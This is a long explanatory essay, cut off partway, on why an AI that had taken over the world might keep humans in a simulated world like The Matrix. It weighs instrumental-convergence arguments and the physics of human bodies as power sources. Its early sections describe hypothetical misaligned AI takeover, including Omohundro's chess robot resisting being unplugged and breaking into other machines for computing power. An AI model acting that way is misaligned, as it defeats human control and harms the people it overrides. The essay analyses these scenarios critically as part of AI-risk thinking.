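# Why an AI might keep humans in a simulated world: the proposed motives and their weaknesses

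## The scenario and what a motive for it must show

The 1999 film *The Matrix* is one of the best-known fictional depictions of a world controlled by AI. In it, a programmer called Neo discovers that his world is a computer simulation run by intelligent machines. Outside the simulation, he and nearly everyone else lie in pods, with cables feeding signals into their brains.

In Scraps from the Loft's *The Matrix (1999)*, a transcript of the film, the backstory comes from Morpheus, the rebel who wakes Neo. He puts the date at about 2199. Humanity built AI early in the twenty-first century and then went to war with it, though he does not know who struck first. The machines ran on solar power, so humans darkened the sky. The machines turned to human bodies for energy instead. They grow people in fields, draw off their electricity and heat, add "a form of fusion", and feed the liquefied dead to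 the living. Morpheus says the simulated world, a copy of life at the end of the twentieth century, has a separate purpose, which is "control".

The scenario therefore needs two motives, one for keeping people and another for simulating a world around them, and a reason for the first need not be a reason for the second. In *Why Make a Matrix?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) called the use of human brains as batteries a "daft idea" and went on to other reasons for building such a world. An AI might conceivably keep people to use their brains for computation, to study them, to confine them as a danger, to hold them as bargaining assets, or because its goals refer directly to humans.

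The question arises for a real AI only after an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. It mainly concerns a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity wanted.

### Pods, emulations and stored scans

In the Matrix scenario, an AI that controls the world keeps human minds alive in a simulated one, usually without their knowledge. It could do this in more than one way, and some ways would take far more resources than others.

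In the pod version, as in the film, the AI keeps biological bodies alive and feeds their brains artificial sensations. It must supply food, warmth and medical care as well as the simulation.

In the emulated version, the person has no biological body. The AI runs the brain as software, in the same computation as the person's surroundings. Bostrom judges that replacing the brains with simulations "would be more efficient" than keeping biological humans in pods. He adds that many philosophers and cognitive scientists believe such a simulation would be conscious if it were detailed and accurate enough. If they are wrong, only the pod version puts a conscious person in a simulated world.

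A stored scan is a record of a brain that is detailed enough to run later but is not currently running. It has no experience, just as a saved program does nothing until someone starts it. It needs a storage medium and some protection against decay, but no simulated world. An AI that held a stored scan of every human would have kept humanity in one sense, though nobody would be living in a Matrix. Many of the reasons for keeping people are reasons for keeping the information in them, and for that purpose a stored scan is a strong alternative to keeping people alive in pods.

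### What almost any AI would want

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. For example, few people want to file a tax return for its own sake, but Bostrom (2012) remarks in *The Superintelligent Will* that filing one is a fairly common instrumental goal in modern societies, because it averts trouble that would interfere with most other things a person wants.

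Bostrom argues that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. For example, he says an AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi, or making paperclips. He also borrows an illustration from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, about old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked why a creature with an entirely different evolutionary history would find her attractive. Stories in which machines keep humans out of spite, or for the pleasure of ruling them, may make the same mistake. An AI could have such a motive, but anyone who proposes it should explain how the AI came to have it.

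An AI's means are easier to predict than its final goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes that Bostrom urges humility about what a superintelligence would want, but not about how it would pursue it. The reason is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of the thesis in *The Basic AI Drives*. He called these common aims "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. The robot can't win more games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to acquire more, by breaking into other machines if that works. A goal that gives weight only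 to chess is enough to produce this behavior, without any hostility. In the talk that accompanied the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro listed the basic resources as "space, time, free energy and matter", where free energy is energy that can do work.

Bostrom argues more cautiously that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal need not limit how many resources an AI uses. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check the count, and then to check the check, as long as it found no better use for them.

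He also says that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks the technology to gather resources easily or faces rivals of similar power. And the thesis predicts which means an AI would value, but not which particular actions it would take, since a superintelligence might find methods that no human has considered. Any test of the Matrix scenario is therefore limited to the motives people have proposed, and can't rule out one that nobody has thought of.

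Matter and free energy are on the list because an advanced technology can turn them into almost anything. Human beings serve a much narrower range of purposes, so they are not on it. Bostrom mentions them in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." An AI can remove a threat, and it can use a physical resource by taking it apart, so neither role by itself is a reason to keep a person alive, let alone to build a world for her.

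### Why efficiency counts against humans

An agent that benefits from more energy also benefits from wasting less of what it has. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro expected such systems to make every joule and every atom count towards their goals. According to his resource balance principle, at the best division of resources, a little more resource would add the same expected utility in every use. In symbols, dU/dr is equal across uses, where U is expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability) and r is the amount of resources that one use receives. If dU/dr were higher for one use, the agent would gain by shifting resources to it.

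The principle also implies that the right share for a use is zero if even the first joule spent on it brings in less than a joule spent elsewhere. Pods full of people would compete with solar panels, computers and factories, so they would have to yield as much per joule and per atom as the best alternative.

A real AI might not be so strict. Omohundro argues that inconsistent preferences lead to losses. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will burn fuel driving in circles without ending up better off. Competitors exploit such faults, so a system able to inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove them first. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies may lose little by leaving some in place, and fixing them takes resources. That is a fair reason to expect some slack, but it gives little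 support to the Matrix scenario. Keeping billions of people in pods or in software would continually use a very large amount of resources, and even a fairly careless optimiser would notice that waste.

The fullest application to human beings is in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It argues against the hope that an AI with a pleasant-sounding taste, such as for art, truth or simplicity, would keep humans because they happen to supply it. To remove the pleasant associations, the supplement uses a taste for symmetry as its example instead.

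The general argument is that whatever humans supply, some other arrangement of the same matter supplies more of it. For example, an AI might care about symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, and humans make many car wheels, but the atoms in a body could form something more symmetrical, and a civilisation's materials could form factories that make symmetrical objects faster. The supplement says *The Matrix* makes the mistake of overlooking such alternatives, since there are better ways to generate heat and electricity than keeping people in pods.

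This is a generalisation from examples, and nobody has proved it. It is most convincing for goods such as heat, electricity or wheels, which are the same whatever their source. It is weaker for products defined by reference to humans. If an AI wants to know how a particular person would have answered a question, or wants something to offer to a party who cares about that person, no rearrangement of her atoms is a better source than she is. The argument then has to be that a record or a model of her would be enough.

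It also depends on the available technology. Better technology takes time and resources to develop, and until it exists, an inferior source may be the most practical one. A newly powerful AI might need human workers for a time. But an AI that can run a convincing world for billions of brains would already have the engineering to build a power plant.

### The chickens

The supplement uses a comparison to farming to consider what might happen if the argument so far is wrong and humans really are the best source of something. Hens are currently the most efficient way to make eggs, but factory farms keep them in very unpleasant conditions because those conditions yield the most eggs for the money. Farmers have also changed the birds, breeding hens that lay faster and meat chickens with breasts so heavy that some of the birds cannot walk.

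By the same reasoning, an AI whose peculiar idea of symmetry ranked humans highly would not need the people now alive in particular. It could clone the most symmetrical living person or engineer better specimens, and store them wherever that took the fewest resources. It would keep even these only until it found something better. Similarly, several companies are already trying to make beef without cattle, and according to the supplement, people better at rearranging atoms would probably keep far fewer cows.

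Some people press farms to treat chickens better because they care about chickens, not because they want cheap eggs. An AI's use for humans would therefore not protect their welfare.

The comparison is a strong argument against the hope of a comfortable life under AI rule, but a weak one against the pods in The Matrix. The film's fields of grown humans, fed on their own dead, are very much what the comparison would predict if humans were useful. It does cast doubt on the simulation, because no farmer gives a battery hen an artificial meadow to look at unless the meadow raises the yield. In the film, the simulation does raise the yield. Agent Smith, one of the programs that police it, recalls in lines Bostrom quotes that people rejected an earlier, perfect world and that "entire crops were lost". A real motive would need a comparable link between what captives experience and what the AI gets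 out of them.

### Four questions

People usually propose motives for keeping humans by working backwards from an outcome. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of the same supplement, describes people who begin with an outcome they like and then look for a reason why an AI would want it too. Few people would like the outcome in The Matrix, but motives for it are proposed in the same backwards way. The remedy is to start with the AI's goal and look for the way to achieve it that takes the fewest resources. This leads to four questions about any proposed motive.

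1. **Does the AI need the thing?** The product must serve a goal that there is some reason to expect in an AI, and the AI must not already have enough of it. If the answer is no, there is no motive.
2. **Are humans its cheapest source?** The comparison is with the best alternative the AI could build, and it counts everything the humans consume. If the answer is no, the AI uses the alternative.
3. **Must their minds be running, not merely stored?** If a stored scan would serve, or a behavioural model (a program that predicts what a person would do without reproducing the workings of the brain), the AI has a reason to keep an archive and no reason to keep anybody conscious.
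4. **Is a simulated world the cheapest way to keep them?** Locked buildings, a patch of land or permanent sedation might do as well. If so, the AI has captives, and there is no Matrix.

A motive supports the full scenario only if the answer to all four questions is yes. For keeping laying hens, the answer to the first three is currently yes: people want eggs, hens are the cheapest source of them, and hens can't lay while frozen. The answer to the last question is no, and the hens are kept in cages.

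The test is for instrumental motives. The second question would not apply to an AI that valued humans for their own sake, because no other arrangement of matter could give it more of what it wanted. The supplement acknowledges that an AI that cared about human welfare might keep people alive and well for that reason. The other questions would still apply, since the AI would have to decide whether to keep its humans awake or in storage and what surroundings to give them. If it valued human beings in general, it might also prefer new ones to the ones it found.

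## Power: the human body as an energy source

Energy easily passes the first of the four questions, since almost any AI would need it. The motive is weaker on the second question, whether humans are the most efficient source. In a newspaper essay, *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom (2003) called it "ridiculous" that machines would keep brains in tanks just to produce power. Two years later, Bostrom wrote that human brains may be many things, but "efficient batteries they are not". Neither essay includes a calculation, but the calculation is short, and it also helps in judging the explanations that the films and their viewers have offered since.

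### Morpheus's figures

In the Scraps from the Loft transcript, Morpheus says a person produces "more bio-electricity than a 120-volt battery" and more than 25,000 BTU of heat. Neither number is a measure of the power a body produces.

Voltage is the energy carried by each unit of electric charge, so the total energy also depends on how much charge flows. Eighty AA cells joined end to end make a 120-volt battery, and so do eighty button cells of the same voltage, which hold a small fraction of the energy. The spark from a doorknob on a dry day can involve thousands of volts but only sting.

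A BTU (British thermal unit) is a unit of energy, the heat that warms a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. It equals about 1,055 joules, so the 25,000 BTU Morpheus cites is 26.4 megajoules. But he doesn't say how long the body takes to produce it. WhatCulture's *The Matrix*, a list of trivia about the film, compares this to saying that a car can move at "50 miles".

If he means 25,000 BTU per day, the body would give off 305 watts, about three times as much as a resting adult. The person would need some 6,300 kilocalories of food a day, roughly what a professional cyclist eats during a hard stage race. If he means per hour, the body would give off 7.3 kilowatts, as much as about seventy resting adults. WhatCulture puts a resting person's output at 356 BTU an hour (104 watts), and at that rate 25,000 BTU would take almost three days.

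### What a body takes in and gives off

An adult typically eats 2,000 to 2,500 kilocalories a day. At 4,184 joules per kilocalorie and 86,400 seconds per day, that averages 97 to 121 watts, about as much as a bright incandescent light bulb uses. Someone who never moves needs less. The science writer Ward, in *Science Behind the Fiction*, puts a 185-pound person at rest at 56 kilocalories an hour, or about 65 watts. The calculations below use 100 watts. A lower figure would not help the machines, because a body that eats less also gives off less energy.

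The heart uses some of this energy to pump blood, and cells use much of the rest to move ions across their membranes and build proteins. The brain alone uses about a fifth. Nearly all of this work happens inside the body and ends up as heat, because friction slows the blood, the ions leak back, and the proteins break down again. A person lying in a pod does almost no work on the outside world, such as lifting boxes. A growing child stores some energy in new tissue, and everyone loses a little in urine and faeces, but the rest warms the pod.

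Under the first law of thermodynamics, energy can't be created or destroyed, so an adult whose weight is steady turns 100 watts of food into at most 100 watts of heat and work combined. The energy a resting body burns still reaches the machines as heat, so Ward isn't quite right to conclude from this law that they lose it. The first law alone rules out a net gain in energy, but it would let the machines get back as much as they put in.

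An AI can't get as much usable energy out of human bodies as it puts into them, because of the second law of thermodynamics. Motors and computers run on work, usually in the form of electricity, and very little of the heat from something as cool as a human body can be turned into work.

### How much of the heat can do work

Suppose the machines put an engine between a body and the room around it. The engine draws heat Q<sub>h</sub> from the body at temperature T<sub>h</sub>, turns part of it into work W, and releases the rest, Q<sub>c</sub>, into the room at temperature T<sub>c</sub>. By the first law of thermodynamics, W = Q<sub>h</sub> − Q<sub>c</sub>.

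The second law says that total entropy, roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out, can't decrease. The body loses entropy Q<sub>h</sub>/T<sub>h</sub> and the room gains Q<sub>c</sub>/T<sub>c</sub>, so the gain must be at least as large as the loss. The engine therefore has to release at least Q<sub>h</sub> × T<sub>c</sub>/T<sub>h</sub> into the room, and the work it can do is limited:

W ≤ Q<sub>h</sub> × (1 − T<sub>c</sub>/T<sub>h</sub>)

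The Carnot limit is the largest share of a heat flow that any engine can turn into work. It equals one minus the ratio of the colder temperature to the hotter one, both measured in kelvin, a scale that starts at absolute zero. A body is at about 310 K (37 °C) and a mild room at 293 K (20 °C), so the limit is 1 − 293/310, or 5.5%. From 100 watts of body heat, a perfect engine could produce 5.5 watts of work, about what a slow phone charger delivers.

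A real engine would get less. Skin is a few degrees cooler than the inside of the body, which reduces the temperature difference the engine can use. Dedoimedo (2026), a personal technology site, points out that a naked person at rest is most comfortable in surroundings of about 27 °C. At that temperature the limit falls to 3.2%.

The efficiency limit rises as the surroundings get colder, and a planet under a darkened sky would be very cold. The machines could insulate each pod so that its heat escaped to the outside air only through an engine. If that air were at −20 °C, the limit would be about 18%.

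But the machines could burn the food instead. Burning it releases about as much heat as digesting it, or slightly more, because the body excretes part of the energy in protein as urea. The heat comes from a flame at more than 1,000 °C instead of a body at 37 °C, so far more of it can become work. An ordinary generator turns about 35% of its fuel's energy into electricity, so the food that keeps one person alive would give about 35 watts, more than six times the maximum her body heat could give in a mild room. A perfect body-heat engine would match the ordinary generator only if the surrounding air were at −72 °C, and air that cold would make the generator more efficient too.

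To use a liquid feed as fuel, the machines would first have to dry it or ferment it into gas, which would use up some of the advantage. If they manufactured the feed, they could leave out the water. Ward suggests that they let humanity die off and burn the food they had meant to pump into the pods. The astronomer and novelist Mike Brotherton (2009) makes a similar point about crops, which can become alcohol or wood fuel without passing through "inefficient humans".

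A heat source can still be useful when little of its heat can be converted to power. Engineers have built plants that run on warm seawater and waste nearly all the heat they take in, but the sun supplies that heat without any fuel. Human bodies produce heat only if they are fed.

Morpheus ends his speech by holding up a battery, so perhaps the machines use people to store energy rather than produce it. People would be very bad at this too. A lithium-ion battery gives back around 90% of the electricity that goes into it, while a body could give back 5% of the energy in its food.

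### Why people and not cattle?

Even an AI that wanted low-temperature heat from food would do better with other organisms. A large dairy cow gives off more than a kilowatt of heat and doesn't need a simulated world to keep her calm. A compost heap would be better still, because its microbes live on straw and manure and can heat it to 60 °C. At that temperature, in a 20 °C room, the Carnot limit is 12%, more than double the limit for a human body.

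Machines that needed only body heat would not have to keep people conscious or simulate a world for them. Living cells produce heat whether or not the person is conscious, so the machines could keep people permanently sedated or breed bodies with hardly any brain. The brain uses a fifth of a person's food, and the machines would save much of that, along with the energy needed to run the simulation.

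### Eight billion bodies

Eight billion people at 100 watts each give off 0.8 terawatts of heat (a terawatt is a trillion watts). At the 5.5% limit, that heat could provide 0.044 terawatts, or 44 gigawatts, of usable power. The table compares this with other sources and with humanity's current power use.

| Source or use | Power in terawatts |
|---|---|
| Work from the heat of eight billion bodies, at the 5.5% limit | 0.044 |
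| Electricity from burning their food at 35% efficiency | 0.28 |
| The world's nuclear reactors, at about one gigawatt each | about 0.4 |
| Humanity's present energy use, all fuels | about 20 |
| Heat flowing out of the Earth's interior | about 47 |
| Sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere | about 174,000 |

The whole human race, attached to perfect engines, would supply about 0.2% of the energy it now uses. The nuclear figure is based on Dedoimedo's count of 430 active reactors in 2025. Dedoimedo also calculates that about 650 large reactors would match the output of ten billion people, but this compares the people's heat with the reactors' electricity, which greatly overstates how much useful energy the pods could supply. Ten billion people could supply at most 55 gigawatts of work, as much as about 35 reactors of the largest current type.

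Ward suggests that the machines could instead use nuclear power or build towers tall enough to reach sunlight above the cloud. Above the atmosphere, direct sunlight carries about 1,360 watts per square metre. At 20% efficiency, panels there that always faced the sun would produce 44 gigawatts from about 160 square kilometres, a square less than 13 kilometres on a side. Building them would be a big project, as would building and servicing eight billion pods.

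### Food under a darkened sky

Almost all the energy in human food was once sunlight. When people darkened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, they would also have stopped crops from growing, leaving the machines with nothing to feed their captives.

The machines could grow crops under lamps. If the plants stored 2% of the electricity as food, a reasonable allowance for a well-run indoor farm, each person's 100 watts of food would require 5,000 watts of lighting. Eight billion people would need 40 terawatts, twice humanity's present energy use, and the machines would get back 0.044 terawatts. They might instead make nutrients in chemical plants, which could waste much less energy. But even a process with no losses would take 100 watts of electricity for every 5.5 watts the body returned. If the machines had coal or oil to turn into food, they could burn it for power instead.

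In the film, the living are fed at least partly on the dead. In a longer version of his speech, which the user tragedienne quotes in *Using humans as batteries* on a physics forum, Morpheus calls people an "easily renewable and completely recyclable" energy source. Mike Brotherton shows why feeding the dead to the living can't work. In a stable population, each person has only one dead body to eat in a lifetime. He allows 100 pounds of meat per body, which at about 2,000 kilocalories per kilogram provides roughly 90,000 kilocalories, enough to feed one adult for about 45 days. The dead person's body had already lost the rest of the energy from its food as heat over the years.

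Feeding the dead to the living, as Morpheus describes, could recycle nitrogen, phosphorus and other nutrients many times, and these might be worth recovering on a ruined planet, but it can't recycle energy.

The film also has an energy source in the Earth's internal heat, which nobody on the surface seems to be using. Tank, one of Morpheus's crew, tells Neo that Zion, the last human city, lies near the Earth's core, "where it's still warm". About 47 terawatts of heat flow out through the Earth's surface, a thousand times the work that eight billion bodies could supply. Most of that heat is too thinly spread to use, but power stations in Iceland and elsewhere already draw on hot rock and steam underground, and a dark sky would not affect them.

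### "A form of fusion"

Morpheus does say that the machines use a "form of fusion" alongside human bodies. Brotherton suspects the phrase is "a science patch", added after someone pointed out that the system needed outside energy.

Fusion can supply the energy to grow people's food, but then the people are useless as a power source. The machines would put in at least 100 watts of fusion power for each person and get back no more than 5.5 watts, so switching off any pod would leave them with more power.

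A more generous reading is that the bodies are somehow part of the fusion process. They could be its fuel, since a small share of the hydrogen in their water is deuterium, a heavier form that can undergo fusion. An adult body contains about two grams of deuterium. Fusing all of it would release around 750 billion joules, roughly three times the heat that a person gives off in eighty years. But an AI could get as much deuterium from about 60 litres of seawater, without having to keep anyone alive.

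Perhaps the fusion reactor needs human energy to start. Real fusion experiments need a large burst of power at the beginning, but a bank of capacitors or a heavy flywheel can deliver it and then recharge from the reactor.

### Electricity and movement

A body can also supply power without a heat engine. Ward quotes a line from *The Animatrix*, a collection of animated films set in the same world, about "the bioelectric thermal and kinetic energy of the human body". The Carnot limit applies only to the thermal energy.

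Cells keep a voltage of under a tenth of a volt across their membranes, and nerves and muscles use it for signalling. The energy for this bioelectricity comes from food, so it is already part of the 100 watts, and very little of it can be drawn off through a wire. In 2012 researchers in Massachusetts drew about one nanowatt (a billionth of a watt) from a guinea pig's inner ear, where a fluid-filled chamber acts as one of the body's strongest natural batteries. At that yield, one device in each of eight billion people would produce about eight watts in total, enough to run one LED bulb.

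Wearable devices that turn skin warmth directly into electricity do better, producing tens of microwatts per square centimetre in an ordinary room. A suit of them covering the whole body would still produce less than a watt.

Movement yields the most power of the three. In 2008 a team led by Max Donelan in Canada reported that generators strapped to both knees produced about 5 watts from ordinary walking. The generators mainly braked the leg at the point in each stride where the muscles would otherwise have to slow it. Pedalling gives far more, because muscle turns the chemical energy of food directly into motion, at about 25% efficiency, without first turning it into heat.

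Suppose a captive pedals for eight hours a day at 75 watts, which averages 25 watts over the whole day. The exercise raises the food energy she needs by about 100 watts, to 200, so the machines get back 12.5% of what they feed her. That is more than double the limit for a body lying still in a mild room, so an AI that had to get its energy from people would do better to make them pedal. Even then, it would get back only about a third as much as it would by burning the food.

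### Fear and longing

In *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021), the fourth film in the series, the Analyst, a program that has rebuilt the Matrix, discovers that certain emotions raise people's energy output. According to This Is Barry's *the matrix resurrections explained plot and ending*, an online guide to the film, the Analyst's theory is that people produce more energy the more he mistreats and manipulates them. Neo and his lover Trinity produce the most, as long as he keeps them near each other but apart.

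Unlike the other explanations, this one gives the machines a reason to run a simulation. If longing produced electricity, the machines would need conscious people with something to long for, and a simulated world might be the most efficient way to provide it. This would answer the third and fourth questions.

Using emotions to produce more heat doesn't fix the physics. Fear raises the heart rate and tenses the muscles, so a frightened person gives off more heat than a calm one. But the extra heat comes from extra food, and at most 5.5% of it could be converted into work. An AI that wanted more heat could lower the temperature instead of interfering in people's relationships, since shivering can increase the body's heat several times over.

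The output of Neo and Trinity is even harder to explain. The fan site Matrix Resolutions calls this plot device the weakest part of the film because the two replace thousands, or perhaps millions, of other people. A thousand people give off 100 kilowatts of heat. A single body that produced that much heat and could not shed it would reach the boiling point of water in under three minutes.

### Whether Morpheus has the purpose right

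Another way to save the story is to suppose that Morpheus is mistaken. He admits that the rebels have "only bits and pieces of information" about the war. He has seen the fields of pods himself, but he may not know what they are for.

The films make it difficult to believe that Morpheus is wrong about humans being a power source, because many of the machines seem to share his view. In the first film, the traitor Cypher asks Agent Smith to put his body back into "a power plant", and Smith doesn't correct him. The narration of *The Animatrix* also describes people as a power supply. In *Resurrections*, the machines fight one another when power runs short after many people have left the Matrix.

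The machines may not depend completely on people for power. In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), Neo reminds the Architect, the program that designed the Matrix, that the machines need humans as an energy source. The Architect replies, "There are levels of survival we are prepared to accept" (Fandom, *Architect*). He might be bluffing, since he wants Neo to believe that the machines would let everyone die. If he means it, the machines have another source that could keep at least part of their civilisation running. Human bodies would then only supplement that source, and if they use more energy than they supply, the machines would have more power without them.

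Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction jokingly offers a more radical defense of the premise. Neo objects that using humans for power breaks the laws of thermodynamics, and Morpheus asks where he learned those laws. Neo went to school inside the Matrix, so the machines could have taught him false physics. If they did, the story can't be refuted from the inside. But this defense doesn't help predict what a real AI would do, because any prediction has to start from the physics that people have measured.

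The simplest way to keep the pods without the energy premise is to have the machines use the captive humans for something else. The screenwriter John August proposed rewriting Morpheus's speech so that the machines use human brains as processors. An early version of the script is often said to have contained the same idea.

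## What it takes to keep a person in a simulated world

Whatever its motive, an AI would need resources to keep humans captive. The amount depends heavily on whether it keeps emulations, stored scans or bodies in pods.

### Keeping a body alive

Hospitals can already do most of what a pod would have to do. Two litres of standard tube feed provide about 2,000 kilocalories, and some people whose intestines have failed live for decades on nutrients dripped into a vein. The pod would also have to supply about 0.8 kilograms of oxygen a day and remove a kilogram of carbon dioxide, a litre or two of urine and some faeces.

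In the film, the captives float in liquid, which makes their temperature harder to control because water carries heat away from the skin about 25 times as fast as still air. A naked person lying in water at 25 °C slowly becomes hypothermic. In water above body temperature, she overheats because she can't shed the 100 watts of heat her body produces. The machines would have to keep the liquid at around 34 °C. It couldn't be plain water, because skin that soaks for weeks softens and breaks down.

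Infection is more dangerous. Every tube or cable that passes through the skin gives bacteria a way in. A hospital patient with a urinary catheter has a 3% to 7% chance per day of acquiring bacteria in the urine, so most patients who keep a catheter for a month acquire them. A sealed pod would keep out new germs, but the bacteria people already carry could still infect them.

None of this requires new science. Edwarda O'Bara, an American who fell into a diabetic coma at 16, lived for another 42 years because her family fed her through a tube and turned her every two hours. An AI with capable robots could presumably do the same for many people.

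### A lifetime of lying still

Much of what scientists know about immobility comes from space research, in which healthy volunteers stay in bed for weeks or months to mimic the effects of weightlessness. Muscles begin to change within days or weeks, while bone loss takes months to detect, according to the review *Towards human exploration of space*. *Cardiovascular autonomic nervous system responses and orthostatic intolerance in astronauts* reports a marked fall in maximal oxygen uptake, a standard measure of fitness, after about two weeks in bed. After twelve weeks, the heart's main pumping chamber had lost mass, though a shift of fluid may explain part of such a loss.

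Exercise prevents much of the damage. Kramer, Gollhofer and colleagues (2017), in *How to prevent the detrimental effects of two months of bed-rest*, studied 23 healthy people and found that short, intense jump training protected bones, muscles, leg strength and oxygen uptake. In *Running vs. resistance exercise to counteract deconditioning induced by 90-day head-down bedrest*, a trial with seven or eight people in each group, running also preserved oxygen uptake but did not prevent orthostatic intolerance (dizziness or fainting on standing up).

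Many of the harms in these studies are losses of abilities, such as standing, that a captive who never leaves her pod would not use. In the film, the rebels have to rebuild Neo's wasted muscles only because they have taken him out of his pod. Blood clots, pressure sores, pneumonia and kidney stones would be more serious problems for the machines. They could stimulate the captive's muscles electrically and give her drugs that slow bone loss.

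Volunteers in bed-rest studies are also adults who grew up walking. Bones and muscles develop under load, so people raised in pods from birth, like those in the film, would probably be much frailer than any volunteer, and nobody knows how long they would live.

*Environmental enrichment through virtual reality as multisensory stimulation* reports that prolonged immobility also affects the immune system, the gut, balance and thinking, and proposes virtual reality as a remedy for some of the harm of bed rest. This would give the machines a medical reason to provide their captives with some virtual experience. It's a weak reason to simulate a whole civilisation, since much simpler sights, sounds and tasks might keep a brain healthy.

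### Connecting the senses

The pod version also needs a two-way link that feeds sensations to the brain and reads its commands to the muscles. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) puts the maximum bandwidth of the human senses at about 100 million (10<sup>8</sup>) bits per second. A good home internet connection carries that much, but getting the data into the nervous system is far harder.

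Each optic nerve contains about a million fibres. To control each fibre separately, the machines would need about two million channels for sight alone, and more for hearing, touch, taste, smell and balance. Neuralink's N1, one of the most advanced brain implants in human trials, has 1,024 electrodes (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*). At one electrode per fibre, two optic nerves would need almost 2,000 such implants.

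The N1 was also designed to read signals out. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French enthusiast site's digest of the company's announcements, counts 21 participants by January 2026. Several of these paralysed participants controlled a computer at 8 to 10 bits per second, about as fast as an able-bodied person with a mouse. That rate measures deliberate output, and the machines would also have to send the person up to 100 million bits per second.

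Writing sensations into the brain is at an earlier stage. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the methods doctors use to stimulate the brain affect large groups of neurons and can't target single cells. In 2021 a team led by Eduardo Fernández in Spain reported that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex saw points of light and could recognise some letters, which is far less than seeing a whole scene.

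However, the machines might not need a channel for every nerve fibre. A cochlear implant uses around 20 electrodes to stimulate a nerve with about 30,000 fibres, and many users can follow speech with it. The brain learns to interpret a crude signal, and people raised in pods would have no better one to compare it with. The machines could also use screens and loudspeakers for sight and hearing, so that only the other senses would need wires.

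The link must catch the brain's commands before they reach the muscles, or the captive would thrash around whenever she ran in the simulation. The brainstem does something similar during dreams by paralysing most of the body. The link must then return the sight and feel of the movement within a small fraction of a second, or she would notice the delay.

The implant would also have to work for a lifetime. Surgeons implanted the first N1 in January 2024, and some of its threads later pulled back from the brain. An older design, the 96-channel Utah array, has recorded for several years in some people. Tu (2026) reviews the safety evidence in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* and finds that it comes from small groups of patients, with incomplete long-term follow-up and little data from removed devices. Tu warns against treating any type of implant as generally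 safe. An AI could replace worn-out implants, but every operation would risk bleeding, infection and scarring.

### A world drawn on demand

The simulated world only has to convince the people in it. Bostrom points out that a simulator can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form. Buildings and other large objects in inhabited places may need continuous simulation, but the simulator can fill in microscopic detail when somebody is about to look. In his 2005 essay, Bostrom gives the example of a book, which needs an appearance, a weight and a texture, but whose atoms don't have to be simulated until a reader puts a page under a microscope.

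Computers are an exception because people build them to use tiny events that nobody watches, and then check the results. The simulator may therefore have to track every logic element. Bostrom adds that simulating a population's computers could eventually take more computation than simulating its brains. 1999 was a sensible period for the film's machines to simulate, since the world had far fewer computers then than it does today.

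Mistakes are easier to repair if the person's brain is emulated. Bostrom suggests that if someone notices an anomaly, the simulator could edit her memory, or rewind a few seconds and rerun the scene. Both remedies require the brain to be software. A world for people in pods has to run in real time, and it has to be right the first time because a biological brain has no saved state to return to and nobody knows how to remove one chosen memory from it.

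A simulation could also save computation by using what Bostrom calls "shadow-people", characters simulated only well enough to fool the fully simulated ones. He doubts that they would necessarily take much less computation, and it's unclear whether something could behave exactly like a person without being conscious. The machines in the film need them less, because most of the people a captive meets are other captives.

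A current games console does about ten trillion operations a second on about 200 watts. That is roughly what it takes to draw a detailed scene for one person, but it doesn't cover simulating smells or the feel of objects. A pod would use a few hundred watts in total, including the person's 100 watts of food and some power for pumps and filters.

### Turning a brain into software

For Zanichelli and colleagues, an emulation reproduces the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation may give the same answers as the brain for different reasons. Their example of a merely behavioural model is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the language model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

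To build an emulation, researchers would first record the activity of the living brain to learn how its neurons respond. Then they would map its structure. The current mapping method destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Finally, a computer would run a model of all the neurons and connections, with simulated senses and muscles attached.

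An emulation may also need some kind of body. Zanichelli and colleagues report an argument that memories and skills depend on the original body, with its particular limbs and hormones. The opposing argument is that people lose limbs and have organs replaced without becoming someone else, so a rough simulated body should be enough. Losing sensory input can disturb a brain's function, so an emulation would probably need some surroundings in either case, though not necessarily a convincing Earth.

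### Where brain emulation stands

Researchers have complete connectomes for a worm with about 300 neurons and for the fruit fly. In September 2026, researchers released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The largest densely reconstructed mouse sample in the 2025 report is a cubic millimetre.

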